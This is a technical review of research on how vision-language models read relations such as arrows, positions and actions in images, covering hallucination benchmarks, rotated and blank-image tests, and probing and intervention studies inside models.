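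The rates are probably higher than they would be for plain captions, because the questions require inferences, such as what season it is, which encourages guessing. GPT-4's ratings also agree only partly with human ratings, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.81 depending on which model wrote the answers. The correlation was lower for every model when GPT-4 judged whole sentences instead of triplets.

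### What MMRel and Reefknot add

*MMRel* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a relation hallucination as a stated relation that agrees with common sense but contradicts the picture, such as "a man drives a car" when he is pushing it. This report calls a similar mistake a prior-following error. The benchmark has about 15,000 yes/no questions and 7,500 open ones on position, actions and comparisons such as size, and it uses both photographs and generated images.

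Nie and colleagues criticize older tests for including false statements that people can reject without seeing the picture, such as "grass is eating the horse". For a picture of a man eating a cake, they might instead ask whether he is baking it. To test position, they swap the two objects, so "dog left of cat" becomes "cat left of dog".

The swapped questions show how much a tendency to answer yes can matter. GPT-4o scored 59.08% on position in photographs. It accepted 98% of the true statements, so it also accepted about 80% of the false ones. It must often have agreed both that the dog was left of the cat and that the cat was left of the dog, which a prior about dogs and cats can't explain.

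MMRel also includes 710 questions about unusual relations. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.35% on them, but it scored only 51.29% on ordinary questions about position in photographs, so its low score on the unusual set is little evidence about priors.

*Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares "perceptive" relations, such as on or behind, with "cognitive" ones, such as eating or watching. It uses about 21,900 questions on photographs from Visual Genome. In multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o was wrong on 40.9% of the perceptive relations and 11.5% of the cognitive ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because captions used in training describe actions in more detail than positions.

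The multiple-choice format may also contribute. The wrong options were chosen at random, and a model can often rule out a random action from the names alone. For example, a boy is unlikely to be parked on his food. When GPT-4o had to answer in its own words, the order reversed, with a higher error rate on cognitive relations (48.8%) than on perceptive ones (42.7%).

### Rotated and noisy photographs

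In *When Relations Break* (May 2026), Shin, Sridhar and colleagues tested newer models on these benchmarks and rotated the photographs by 90 degrees. The table shows accuracy on 3,466 R-Bench questions.

| Model | Upright | Turned clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.15% | 78.51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.69% | 72.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.97% | 48.93% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 81.16% | 77.29% |
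| LLaVA-Next 8B | 80.29% | 78.85% |
| InternVL2 8B | 79.80% | 75.36% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 78.02% | 72.07% |
| DeepSeek-Janus 7B | 64.66% | 64.66% |

DeepSeek-Janus also scored exactly 64.66% when the photographs were turned counterclockwise, with 2,241 correct answers each time. If a model used the photographs, turning them would almost certainly change its number of correct answers at least slightly.

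The most likely explanation is that the model answered yes to every question. Doing so would score 65.1% on R-Bench's full set of whole-picture questions, and a random sample of 3,466 could easily differ from that by half a point. This isn't certain, because Shin and colleagues don't report how many of their questions have yes as the correct answer. The scoring program could also be at fault. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* describes programs that search a model's output for "yes" or "no", and a faulty search could turn varied replies into a constant answer. Counting the yes answers and reading some of the raw replies would show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the unchanged score isn't evidence that the model handles rotation well.

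If about 65% of the correct answers are yes, a model that scores 80% is only about 15 points above one that ignores the picture and always answers yes. Invented relations also can't explain all of Gemini's drop to 48.93%. It got 1,770 questions wrong, but only about 1,225 questions would describe false relations, so in at least about 545 cases it must have denied a true relation or given no usable answer.

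The losses on MMRel were much larger. GPT-5.1, for example, fell from 89.83% to 58.82%. But Shin and colleagues kept the original answers after turning the photographs clockwise, which moves whatever was on the left to the top. They argue that people correct for the rotation mentally. A model that described the turned picture literally would still lose points without inventing anything.

Telling GPT-5.1 how far a picture had been turned barely improved its accuracy on Reefknot, but turning the picture back brought it to within about half a point of the score on the original pictures. A small separate program detected the orientation correctly more than 99% of the time.

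Shin and colleagues report that blur, pixelation and similar image damage lowers GPT-5.1's R-Bench score by 9 to 12 points, but they mistakenly measured the drop from its MMRel score of 89.83%. Compared with its actual R-Bench score of 80.15%, the changes range from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.1. On Reefknot, noise did reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions about perceptive relations, from 74% to between 62% and 65%.

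### Limits of unedited photographs

On ordinary photographs, a model that follows a prior about how two objects relate is usually right. Zellers and colleagues measured how often this works in Visual Genome, the source of Reefknot's images and MMRel's photographs. When only the names of two related objects were known, guessing the most frequent relation for that pair was correct 70% of the time. The five most frequent relations included the correct one 97% of the time.

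If the usual relation is right 70% of the time, a model that always follows its prior would score 70%, and one that reads half of the relations and follows its prior for the rest would score 85%. In Reefknot and MMRel, the usual relation is probably right less than 70% of the time, because their makers removed some obvious questions and wrote plausible false ones. In Tri-HE, six models had relation hallucination rates 1 to 4 points lower on the pairs of objects they mentioned most often, which could mean either that they read familiar relations better or that their priors were more often right. A collection of unedited photographs can't separate these explanations, but matched reversals like those in the UML diagrams can.

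Missing labels make a model look worse than it is. Hosseini, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *ReLIC-SGG*, point out that annotators usually record only one or a few relations for each pair of objects. They might label a person as "on" a skateboard and leave out "standing on". *Hallucinate, Ground, Repeat* (2025) describes a lamp on a stand in Visual Genome with no label for that relation.

In triplet scoring, a true statement that the scene graph doesn't support counts as a hallucination. If a model's real error rate is h, and the scene graph fails to support a share m of its true statements, the measured rate is

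h + m(1 − h)

If 10% of a model's statements are false and the labels fail to support 15% of the true ones, the measured error rate will be 23.5%, more than double the real rate. Wu, Chung and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing photographs with at least five labelled relations, adding human-checked triplets, and letting GPT-4 make inferences. Any remaining gaps in the labels probably affect relations more than objects, since one pair of objects can have many true relations. Even slightly more missing labels for relations than for objects could account for the 1.1-point difference between Tri-HE's average error rates for the two.

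## Answers and explanations given without the picture

The blank-image test repeats the questions with the picture removed or blank, and it needs no edited diagrams or scene graphs. If the model still scores above chance, the extra correct answers must come from the wording of the question, the answer options or what the model learned in training.

### Reading a blank-image score

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly with the pictures and 40% without them. Random guessing would get 25% right. The model therefore scores 15 points above chance from the text alone, and the pictures add another 40.

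Dividing 40 by 80 suggests that half of the model's performance survives without the pictures. But a model that got nothing from the text would still keep 25/80, or 31%, by guessing. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a fairer figure:

(40 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 27%

The blank score also gives an estimate of k, the share of questions the model can answer from the text alone. If the model guesses at random among four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% means k is 20%.

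*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) traces many of the scores that models keep without the image to models that always gave the same answer, which happened to be a common correct one. If B is correct for 40% of questions, a model that always answers B scores 40% without knowing anything. The chance baseline should then be 40%, the share of the most common correct answer, rather than 25%.

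Refusals distort the comparison in the other direction. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), models had to reply A or B, but most of GPT-4o's replies without an image were neither. Its score was 65.6 points higher with images, but part of that difference comes from replies the scoring program couldn't accept. Declining to answer is arguably the right response to a missing picture, so experimenters should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

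The same benchmark avoids the baseline problem by pairing pictures that have opposite correct answers to the same question, much as Goyal and colleagues did. As expected, four models scored exactly 50% without images. With images, GPT-4.1-mini gained 29.7 points. LLaVA gained only 3.7, which could be due to chance.

### Diagrams from Wikipedia

In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) applied the test to diagrams. They collected 7,500 from Wikipedia, including charts, maps and scientific illustrations, and used 1,500 of them to test 15 open models. Developers often train models on Wikipedia, so a model may be able to answer questions about these diagrams from memory.

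Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote four multiple-choice questions for each diagram. One is about recognizing a thing in the diagram (entity recognition), one is about how things are related, and two require background knowledge or further reasoning. Gemini also listed each diagram's content as triplets, which Chi and colleagues turned into a plain graph and into sentences. The table shows average accuracy.

| What the model receives | Entity recognition | Relation understanding | Background knowledge | Visual reasoning |
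|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| Plain graph | 76.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| Sentences | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.1% |

Chi and colleagues argue that recognizing the things in a diagram is the simplest step, so models should score highest on it. A model that can't identify those things should struggle to work out how they are related. Since the models scored about 5 points higher on the questions about relations, Chi and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling facts.

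That may be partly true, but the gap is weak evidence for it. To make sure the questions needed the diagram, Chi and colleagues had Gemini attempt them without it, and discarded a diagram if Gemini got the entity question right twice. They didn't apply this filter to the relation questions, so more of those may be answerable from the text. A model could answer them by recalling facts, but also by using clues in the options.

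The models also did slightly worse on entities when they received the content as sentences instead of a picture. Some of the entity questions may be harder or have faulty answers.

Much of the gap comes from BLIP-3, which scored 42.9% on entities and 72.7% on relations. Without it, the average gap shrinks from 5.2 to about 3.4 points. BLIP-3's results are suspect because its scores for the original diagrams and the plain graphs are identical on all four kinds of question. Like DeepSeek-Janus's unchanged score on turned photographs, this suggests that the model ignored the images or that something went wrong with the scoring. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the strongest models, had a gap of only 1.3 points.

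Chi and colleagues make conflicting statements about model size. They first write that larger models are less likely to rely on recall, because the gap between relations and entities shrinks as Qwen models grow. They then conclude that recall tends to be more pronounced in larger models. Their table shows no clear trend. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the gap is 2.2, 1.1, 1.8 and 1.3 points.

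Chi and colleagues ran the blank-image test only on the entity questions, which they considered the least likely to benefit from recalled facts. They report that some models did about as well without the diagram as with it, and that the largest Qwen model scored lower than the smallest on blank images. They put the overall effect at "≈15%" but don't define this figure. If it means 15 points above chance, the models averaged about 40% on blank images, half their score with the diagrams. That would be notable for questions that had passed the filter. The result can't be extended to the relation questions, because they never asked those without the diagram.

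### Descriptions of missing pictures

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) examines what models write when the picture is missing. Its test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to circuit diagrams. Each question refers to an image, but the researchers attached none. They call a response a mirage if it describes the image without mentioning that it is missing or expressing doubt. GPT-5 judged the responses.

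The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most of the models produced them for 90% to 100% of the questions. The UML and CT experiments used similar instructions to discourage reliance on priors, but here the instruction seems to have implied that there was an image to describe.

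Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces the researchers used. Adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. The models may be going along with whatever the user presupposes. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) suggests this explanation for models that accept false premises about scientific figures, though its experiments can't rule out poor vision as the cause.

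Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six existing benchmarks with and without the images. They report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images, with a range of 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks. These ratios aren't corrected for chance. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images, so a model that scored 75% with the images would keep two thirds of that by guessing at random.

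For three of the benchmarks, they report how many questions each of three models answered correctly without images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these counts.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept, chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (5 options) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
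| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5 options) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (4 options) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

A substantial share of the accuracy remains without images, even after subtracting chance. But the counts contradict one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro, the images added 36.7 points to a score without images of 32.1% on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM.

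The wording of the blank test also affects accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They suspect that a model that acts as if it has an image picks up patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly. Whatever the reason, telling a model that the image is missing may lead researchers to underestimate how much it can answer from the text.

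Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the benchmark, it outscored the leading multimodal models, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that many of the benchmark's answers can be inferred from its text alone, but it does not show that the other models used the same clues.

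Researchers often remove questions that any of several models can answer without the image, but this also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed randomly and independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. Asadi and colleagues removed 77% of MicroVQA this way, so luck could account for a large part of what they removed. To allow for lucky guesses, *DatBench* (2026), which ran 27 models without images, sets a higher threshold for removing multiple-choice questions.

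How much the image helps also varies with the subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found that images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains. A blank-image score measured on photographs therefore can't replace one measured on diagrams.

### When a model writes that it can see the arrow

Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. When asked what a circuit in a nonexistent schematic did, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro described an audio amplifier chip labeled LM386 with its output connected to a speaker, inventing both the components and the connection between them. Without a microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical details.

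A model's statement that it can see an arrow from Elephant to Mammal is very weak evidence that the diagram contains one, because the model might have written the same sentence with no diagram. Asking it to describe the arrowhead doesn't help much, since it can invent those details too. GPT-4o's unchanged answers about the food web without arrows are a milder case, because the image still showed the animals.

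Ahmed and colleagues propose that a model without a picture answers as though it had the most likely picture for the question. In their notation, q is the question, a the answer and v* the most likely image:

p(a | q, no image) ≈ p(a | q, v*)

For a question about inheritance between Elephant and Mammal, the most likely image is a correctly drawn class diagram, so the invented arrow would agree with the prior. They assume this in their theory and did not measure it inside a model.

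They also show why ordinary training does little to prevent the problem. A model learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers in its training data. Compared with a model that makes the best use of the image, the best possible model that ignores it has an extra loss of

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and the second is what remains once the image is also given. Suppose 95% of the arrows in the training diagrams point in the usual direction and the image always settles the answer. A model that ignores the image then loses only 0.29 bits of information per question, compared with 1 bit if half of the arrows pointed each way. Training on mostly correct diagrams therefore rewards a model very little for reading arrows.

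### Looking for mirages inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect mirages from a model's internal states when the model is given an image. They trained probes on Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B to separate "mirage-like" answers from others.

Nobody can see directly whether an answer came from the image, so the researchers ran each question with and without it and compared the answers. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, expressed uncertainty or wrote that it couldn't answer. They left out the cases in between. To keep the probes from just learning the topic, they paraphrased each question and formed pairs in which the same image and nearly the same question produced one answer of each kind.

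The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs from three benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%. The first two probes use the main stream of information passing between the model's layers.

| Classifier | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the state with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Probe on the difference between the states with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |
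| Text of the response only | 64.9% | 52.2% |

The probe on the state with the image is only 7 to 9 points better than a classifier that reads the response. The difference probe does much better, but it has an advantage because the labels also come from comparing the two runs. Someone who can run the model with and without the image could compare the answers directly.

The labels have a more serious problem for anyone interested in relations. When a model correctly reads an ordinary diagram, it may well give the same answer it would have given without the diagram, and Ben-Levi and colleagues would label that answer mirage-like. The probes may therefore partly detect cases where the picture agrees with the answer the model would give anyway, rather than cases where the model did not use the picture.

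Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and another in which it forms an internal representation of a false image. The probes did best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the questions behind mirage-like answers as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. This could mean that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly involve false images, while the other two datasets produce both kinds. But training separate probes on the questions that did and didn't seem to need the image brought no improvement.

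### Editing the feature that an explanation cites

One way to test an explanation is to change the feature it mentions. In an example from *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), a model identified a sport as rugby and cited the oval ball. When the researchers replaced the ball with a round soccer ball and asked again, the model still answered rugby and still cited the oval ball.

Their method, explanation-driven counterfactual testing, has four steps:

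1. The model answers a question about an image and explains its answer.
2. A language model picks out up to two visual features that the explanation cites.
3. An image editor changes those features, and a program checks that the rest of the picture stays mostly the same.
4. The model answers and explains again, and a language model judges both responses against the edit.

Editing the picture doesn't always change the correct answer. If a model recognizes a car by its headlights and tires, removing the headlights leaves enough evidence for the same answer, but the model must no longer cite the headlights in its explanation. A response scores 1 if both the answer and the explanation fit the edited picture, and 0 otherwise.

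Six models averaged between 0.44 (Gemma 3 27B) and 0.60 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) across 300 pairs of images and questions. All six scored lowest on the 60 questions about spatial relationships and orientation in three dimensions, from 0.22 to 0.43. The scores depend somewhat on the judge. With GPT-5.2 both judging and picking out features, Gemini scored 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the image editor. Human judgments broadly support the automatic scoring, though. Two annotators agreed with each other on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic score matched theirs on 83 of those.

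A pass means only that the edit exposed no inconsistency, and a failure does not prove that the model ignored the picture, because it may have used the original feature and missed the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found a clear case among VLMs that evaluate other models' reasoning. On 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision always rated correct reasoning above reasoning with a false visual claim. But when they edited the image to make the false claim true, its verdicts changed no more often than after a harmless re-encoding of the image. They recommend reporting both results, because the ratings on original images can show that a model used those images even if it scores low on edited ones.

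### Planting a false relation in the reasoning

Explanations can also affect what a model concludes. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, planted errors in step-by-step reasoning about short videos to test whether models would detect them. They started with 100 questions and correct chains of reasoning. GPT-4o broke each step into things, attributes and relations, and suggested false replacements. For each model, the researchers chose the replacement to which that model assigned the highest probability, then had it continue from the altered text while it still had access to the video.

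Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted a planted false relation in 62% to 85% of cases, either repeating it or inventing visual details to support it. They openly corrected it in 0% to 4%. In most of the remaining cases, they reached a correct answer without mentioning the error. They accepted false objects more often, in 76% to 93% of cases.

Accepting the error didn't always lead to a wrong final answer. When the false relation was in the first step, Keye-1.5-8B accepted it in 85% of cases but still answered 64% of the questions correctly. The task may also have encouraged acceptance, because the models had to continue a chain of reasoning rather than review it. Still, a wrong relation early in a long answer may go uncorrected, and later steps that agree with it are little evidence that it is right.

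The picture can keep some influence even then. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined cases in which a model's reasoning led it to the wrong option. For each option, it compared the score given the real image with the average score given a blank, blurred or unrelated one. By the end of the reasoning, the real image raised the correct option's score by 0.074 and the wrong option's by 0.015. This difference was too small to outweigh the text, so the wrong option still ranked first.

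### What a blank image can't settle

A model that can answer without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. A model that reads arrows and one that relies on its prior can get the same score on blank images, so telling them apart requires a test with a reversed arrow. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

A low blank-image score can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose a food web shows an owl and a shrew, and the question is "Which animal at the top of the diagram eats the one at the bottom?" A model needs the picture to identify the animals, so it does badly without it. With the picture, it can recognize both animals and recall what owls eat, without using the arrow. A low score without the picture therefore doesn't show that the model uses the relation drawn in it.

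Swapping pictures gives a more specific test. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaces an X-ray either with another that has the same correct answer or with one that has the opposite answer. Among the questions that a model first got right, the measure is

share of answers that change after an opposite-answer swap − share that change after a same-answer swap

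A model that gives the same answer for every image scores 0, and one that always reads the finding correctly scores 1. Subtracting the second share corrects for answers that change just because the image looks different. For a class diagram, the same-answer swap could move the boxes or change the line style but keep the arrow's direction. The opposite-answer swap would make the same changes and also reverse the arrow.

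## Where the drawn relation is lost inside the model

Reversing an arrow shows whether a model's answer depends on the arrow's direction, but if the answer stays the same, the test can't show where that information was lost. The vision encoder may not have recorded the direction, the language model may have received it without using it, or a prior may have outweighed it at the end. To distinguish these cases, researchers examine and change the numbers inside the model, which they can do only if the model is downloadable. Most of the models in this section have 10 billion parameters or fewer.

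### Probing and causal intervention

A language model processes its input in layers. After each layer, every visual token and every word has a hidden state, a vector that the next layer takes as input. Qwen2.5-VL 7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 3,584 numbers.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and we wanted to know whether they record which way an arrow between boxes A and B points. We could show the model many diagrams, half with the arrow pointing each way, save the state from the same place each time, and fit a rule of the form

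score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b

so that the score is positive when the arrow runs from A to B and negative when it runs from B to A. This rule is a linear probe. If training gives w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and b = −3, the state (5, 4) scores 1, so the probe's answer is "A to B". If the probe is right on 90% of new diagrams, the state contains information about direction.

The model may still not use h₂. A causal intervention tests this by changing the state and letting the model finish its answer. We could replace (5, 4) with (5, 1), a state saved from the reversed diagram, and leave everything else unchanged. If the answer flips, the later layers use that state. If it doesn't, they may not use it, or they may also get the direction from elsewhere. Copying a state from another run is called activation patching, and overwriting it with zeros or an average is called ablation. Overwriting almost any state can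 disturb a model, so researchers compare the result with the effect of overwriting randomly chosen states.

A probe can also fail when the information is present. The direction may be spread over several states, or stored in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

### Edges without a direction

Yoshida and colleagues applied both methods to plain graphs with five lettered nodes. Qwen3-VL 8B could usually tell whether an edge existed but was right about its direction only 53.9% of the time. The other three models they tested scored between 49.5% and 50.0% on direction.

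Despite these scores, Qwen3-VL 8B can read arrows in some diagrams. It correctly answered 98% of the questions about lettered boxes in Cheng and colleagues' class diagrams, which had two boxes and one line, with the notation explained in the prompt. Yoshida and colleagues' graphs are more crowded, and their question is less clear: "What is the direction of the edge between node A and node B?", with "forward" and "backward" as the choices. A model has to assume that "forward" means from A to B. If it took "forward" to mean toward the right of the page, it would score about 50% on random layouts even if it read every arrowhead correctly. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the model also scored only 55.9% when asked whether a path leads from A to B, a question that doesn't use those words.

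To find out whether the direction was present inside the model, Yoshida and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of image patches and of the words in the question. Their early probes relied on shortcuts. For example, a probe for the colour of node A output the colour of whatever patch it received, whether or not the patch belonged to A. The researchers fixed this by adding training diagrams with no node A, for which the correct output was "absent". They then tested the probes on layouts that weren't in the training data.

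They count a probe as successful if its accuracy exceeds one divided by the number of possible answers, which is 50% for direction. For each layer of image patches, they report the accuracy at the best patch. Each test set has 200 diagrams, 100 for each direction, so a probe that guessed at random would exceed 50% on a given patch nearly half the time. Over 100 unrelated patches, the best one would average about 59% by luck. Neighbouring patches have similar states, so the inflation is probably smaller, but a best score just above 50% is still almost no evidence of a signal. Averaging over several layouts doesn't remove this inflation, because the best patch is chosen separately for each one.

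On the plain graphs, the patch probes for edge properties barely reached even this standard. Probes on the words gave better evidence. Their accuracy rose sharply at the words that name the two nodes and stayed high up to the last layer, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. No single patch is likely to show A, B and the arrowhead together, so the language model may be assembling the direction from several patches once the question has named the nodes.

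The interventions can't show whether the model uses this information. Yoshida and colleagues replaced the states of all patches where a probe had succeeded with an average state, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from replacing the same number of random patches. For the shape of a node, the difference was as large as 55.7 points, so the model was clearly using those patches. For edge direction, it ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.8. But as they acknowledge, a model already near chance has almost no accuracy to lose. They also replaced only image patches, not the words where the direction was easiest to detect.

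Stronger evidence comes from a training experiment by Yoshida and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-VL 8B on 4,900 examples from their graphs while keeping the vision encoder frozen. Its accuracy on direction rose from 53.9% to 70.8%. Training may have taught the model what "forward" meant, but that couldn't have helped if the encoder's output contained nothing about direction. Training the encoder as well raised accuracy only slightly more, to 72.7%. The original encoder was therefore passing on some information about direction that the language model wasn't using.

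The flowchart results seem more likely to reflect a prior. Yoshida and colleagues asked about the arrow between boxes labelled "Return True" and "End", and reversed it in half of the pictures. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 50.0%. The simplest explanation is that it gave the same answer every time, perhaps that "Return True" leads to "End", as it normally would in a program. Probes found the arrow's direction in the middle layers, at the words naming the boxes, but not in the last layer. On the plain graphs, where the labels suggest no direction, the signal lasted to the last layer. A prior that displaced the visual information partway through the model could explain this difference, but so could the flowcharts' longer labels, larger images or different layouts.

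### Whether encoders learn arrows

*Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*, a 2025 paper from researchers at Hitachi, places the problem earlier, in the encoder. It tested two versions of CLIP, an encoder that many VLMs have used, on random graphs with up to eight lettered nodes. Probes on the original encoders correctly identified which letters were present at least 95.9% of the time, but an arrow's direction only 51.8% and 50.9% of the time.

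The researchers then trained the encoders on about 90,000 graphs, each with a text listing its arrows. Training moved the vector for each picture closer to the vector for its own text and away from the vectors for other texts. Because the arrows and layouts were random, the encoders could not infer direction from the letters or their positions. Probe accuracy on direction rose to about 86% for both encoders, so this kind of encoder can learn arrows when the training data contains no other cue to their direction.

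They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, to list the arrows from each encoder's frozen output. They scored the lists by F1, which penalizes both missed and invented arrows. With the larger encoder, GPT-2 scored 0.668 before the encoder's extra training and 0.966 after. They conclude that adapting the language model isn't enough and that the encoder is the bottleneck.

However, the F1 of 0.668 suggests that the original encoder recorded some directions. If GPT-2 had identified every connected pair but chosen each arrow's direction at random, half of its arrows would have been right, for an F1 of 0.5. It could have reached 0.667 by listing both directions for every pair, but none of its training examples did that. More likely, GPT-2 used information about direction that the linear probe had missed.

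The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both sets of results are consistent with an encoder that passes on a weak signal about direction and a language model that hasn't learned to use it fully. The studies also test different encoders, and Qwen3-VL's is several years newer than CLIP.

Training data may explain part of the weakness on the language side. Yoshida and colleagues searched the public training data of LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, for text about arrows. Only 161 of its 558,128 pretraining examples and 646 of its 665,298 instruction examples described which way an arrow points. They searched only the text, and other models' data may differ.

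A model's accuracy can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the drawing. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Geetha, Rakhmasari et al., 2025), a student project at ETH Zurich, tested Qwen3-VL 4B on pictures of two to five coloured shapes. The model was right 92.1% of the time when the question named both ends of an arrow, as in "Where does the arrow between the cyan circle and orange rectangle point to?", but only 51.2% of the time when asked which objects were connected, and 61.8% when asked about relative position without an arrow.

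Geetha and colleagues attribute the difference to clues in the text. The direction question reveals that an arrow exists and where to look for it, while the other arrow question requires a search. The options could also help if only one of the two named shapes is among them, since the model could then choose it without looking at the arrowhead. That would partly explain why a smaller model did so much better on direction than Qwen3-VL 8B did on Yoshida and colleagues' graphs.

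The same project shows why a failed probe proves little. Its probes for arrow direction stayed near chance in every layer, although the model usually answered correctly. The researchers trained the probes on attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the input draws on the others, and averaged the maps over all 32 attention heads in a layer. The averaging may have erased the direction, or the maps may never have contained it.

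An experiment from November 2026 traces left/right information to the position codes that most encoders attach to each patch to record its row and column. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) reversed the column numbers but left every pixel where it was, so a patch from the left edge carried the code for the right edge. They tested one model from each of three families on 383 left/right questions. After the reversal, the models' answers matched the answers for a truly mirrored picture on 84.3% to 93.2% of the questions, compared with only 6.3% to 19.8% before it.

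The language model also receives position numbers for its visual tokens. Reversing these numbers changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the mirrored picture. In these models, information about left and right therefore comes almost entirely from the encoder's position code.

With only two possible answers, any edit that disrupts a model can look like a reversal. Shifting the column numbers by half the width of the picture, which doesn't mirror it, changed 78% to 84% of the same kind of answers. But random shuffles changed answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it, so order does matter. Cui and colleagues also found that in most of the remaining errors, models gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. This resembles GPT-4o's tendency to agree both that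 the dog is left of the cat and that the cat is left of the dog. Here the model may encode both objects' positions but fail to connect them to the right names.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* shows how a successful probe can mislead. It used 1,047 questions with two possible answers, such as left or right, about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. It compared the accuracy of probes on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with the model's own accuracy on the real picture and on a plain grey one.

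| Relation | Probe | Model, real picture | Model, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on above and below, where removing the picture made no difference to the model's score. Amplifying the signal for above and below inside the model raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 79%. The same change raised accuracy by 19 points with the grey picture, compared with 21 with the real one, so the intervention had strengthened a prior. Without the grey-picture results, a reader of the first two columns would probably conclude that the model represents which object is above the other but fails to use that information, and the intervention would seem to confirm it.

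The researchers describe this prior as a tendency to answer "above", but always answering "above" would give 50% accuracy when the two correct answers are weighted equally, and the model scored 70.3% on the grey picture. The model must have been using the names in the question, much as a person would guess that a lamp is above a floor. Its hidden states also contain those names, so the probe could have learned the same associations. Training a probe on states from the grey picture would show how much of the original probe's 94.1% came from the words.

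For depth, the model did worse with the picture than without it, which fits the researchers' conclusion that models use depth information backwards. But the researchers also suspect that the model and the benchmark may define "front" differently. An object "in front" of another could be nearer the camera or farther along the direction the camera faces. A model that used the opposite meaning would score far below 50% even if it read the scene correctly. Changing the wording to "closer" and "farther" raised accuracy only from 28.1% to 32.7%, but this doesn't rule out a difference in definitions if the new answers were derived from the old labels. On another benchmark, the same model chose the object closer to the camera 72.8% of the time.

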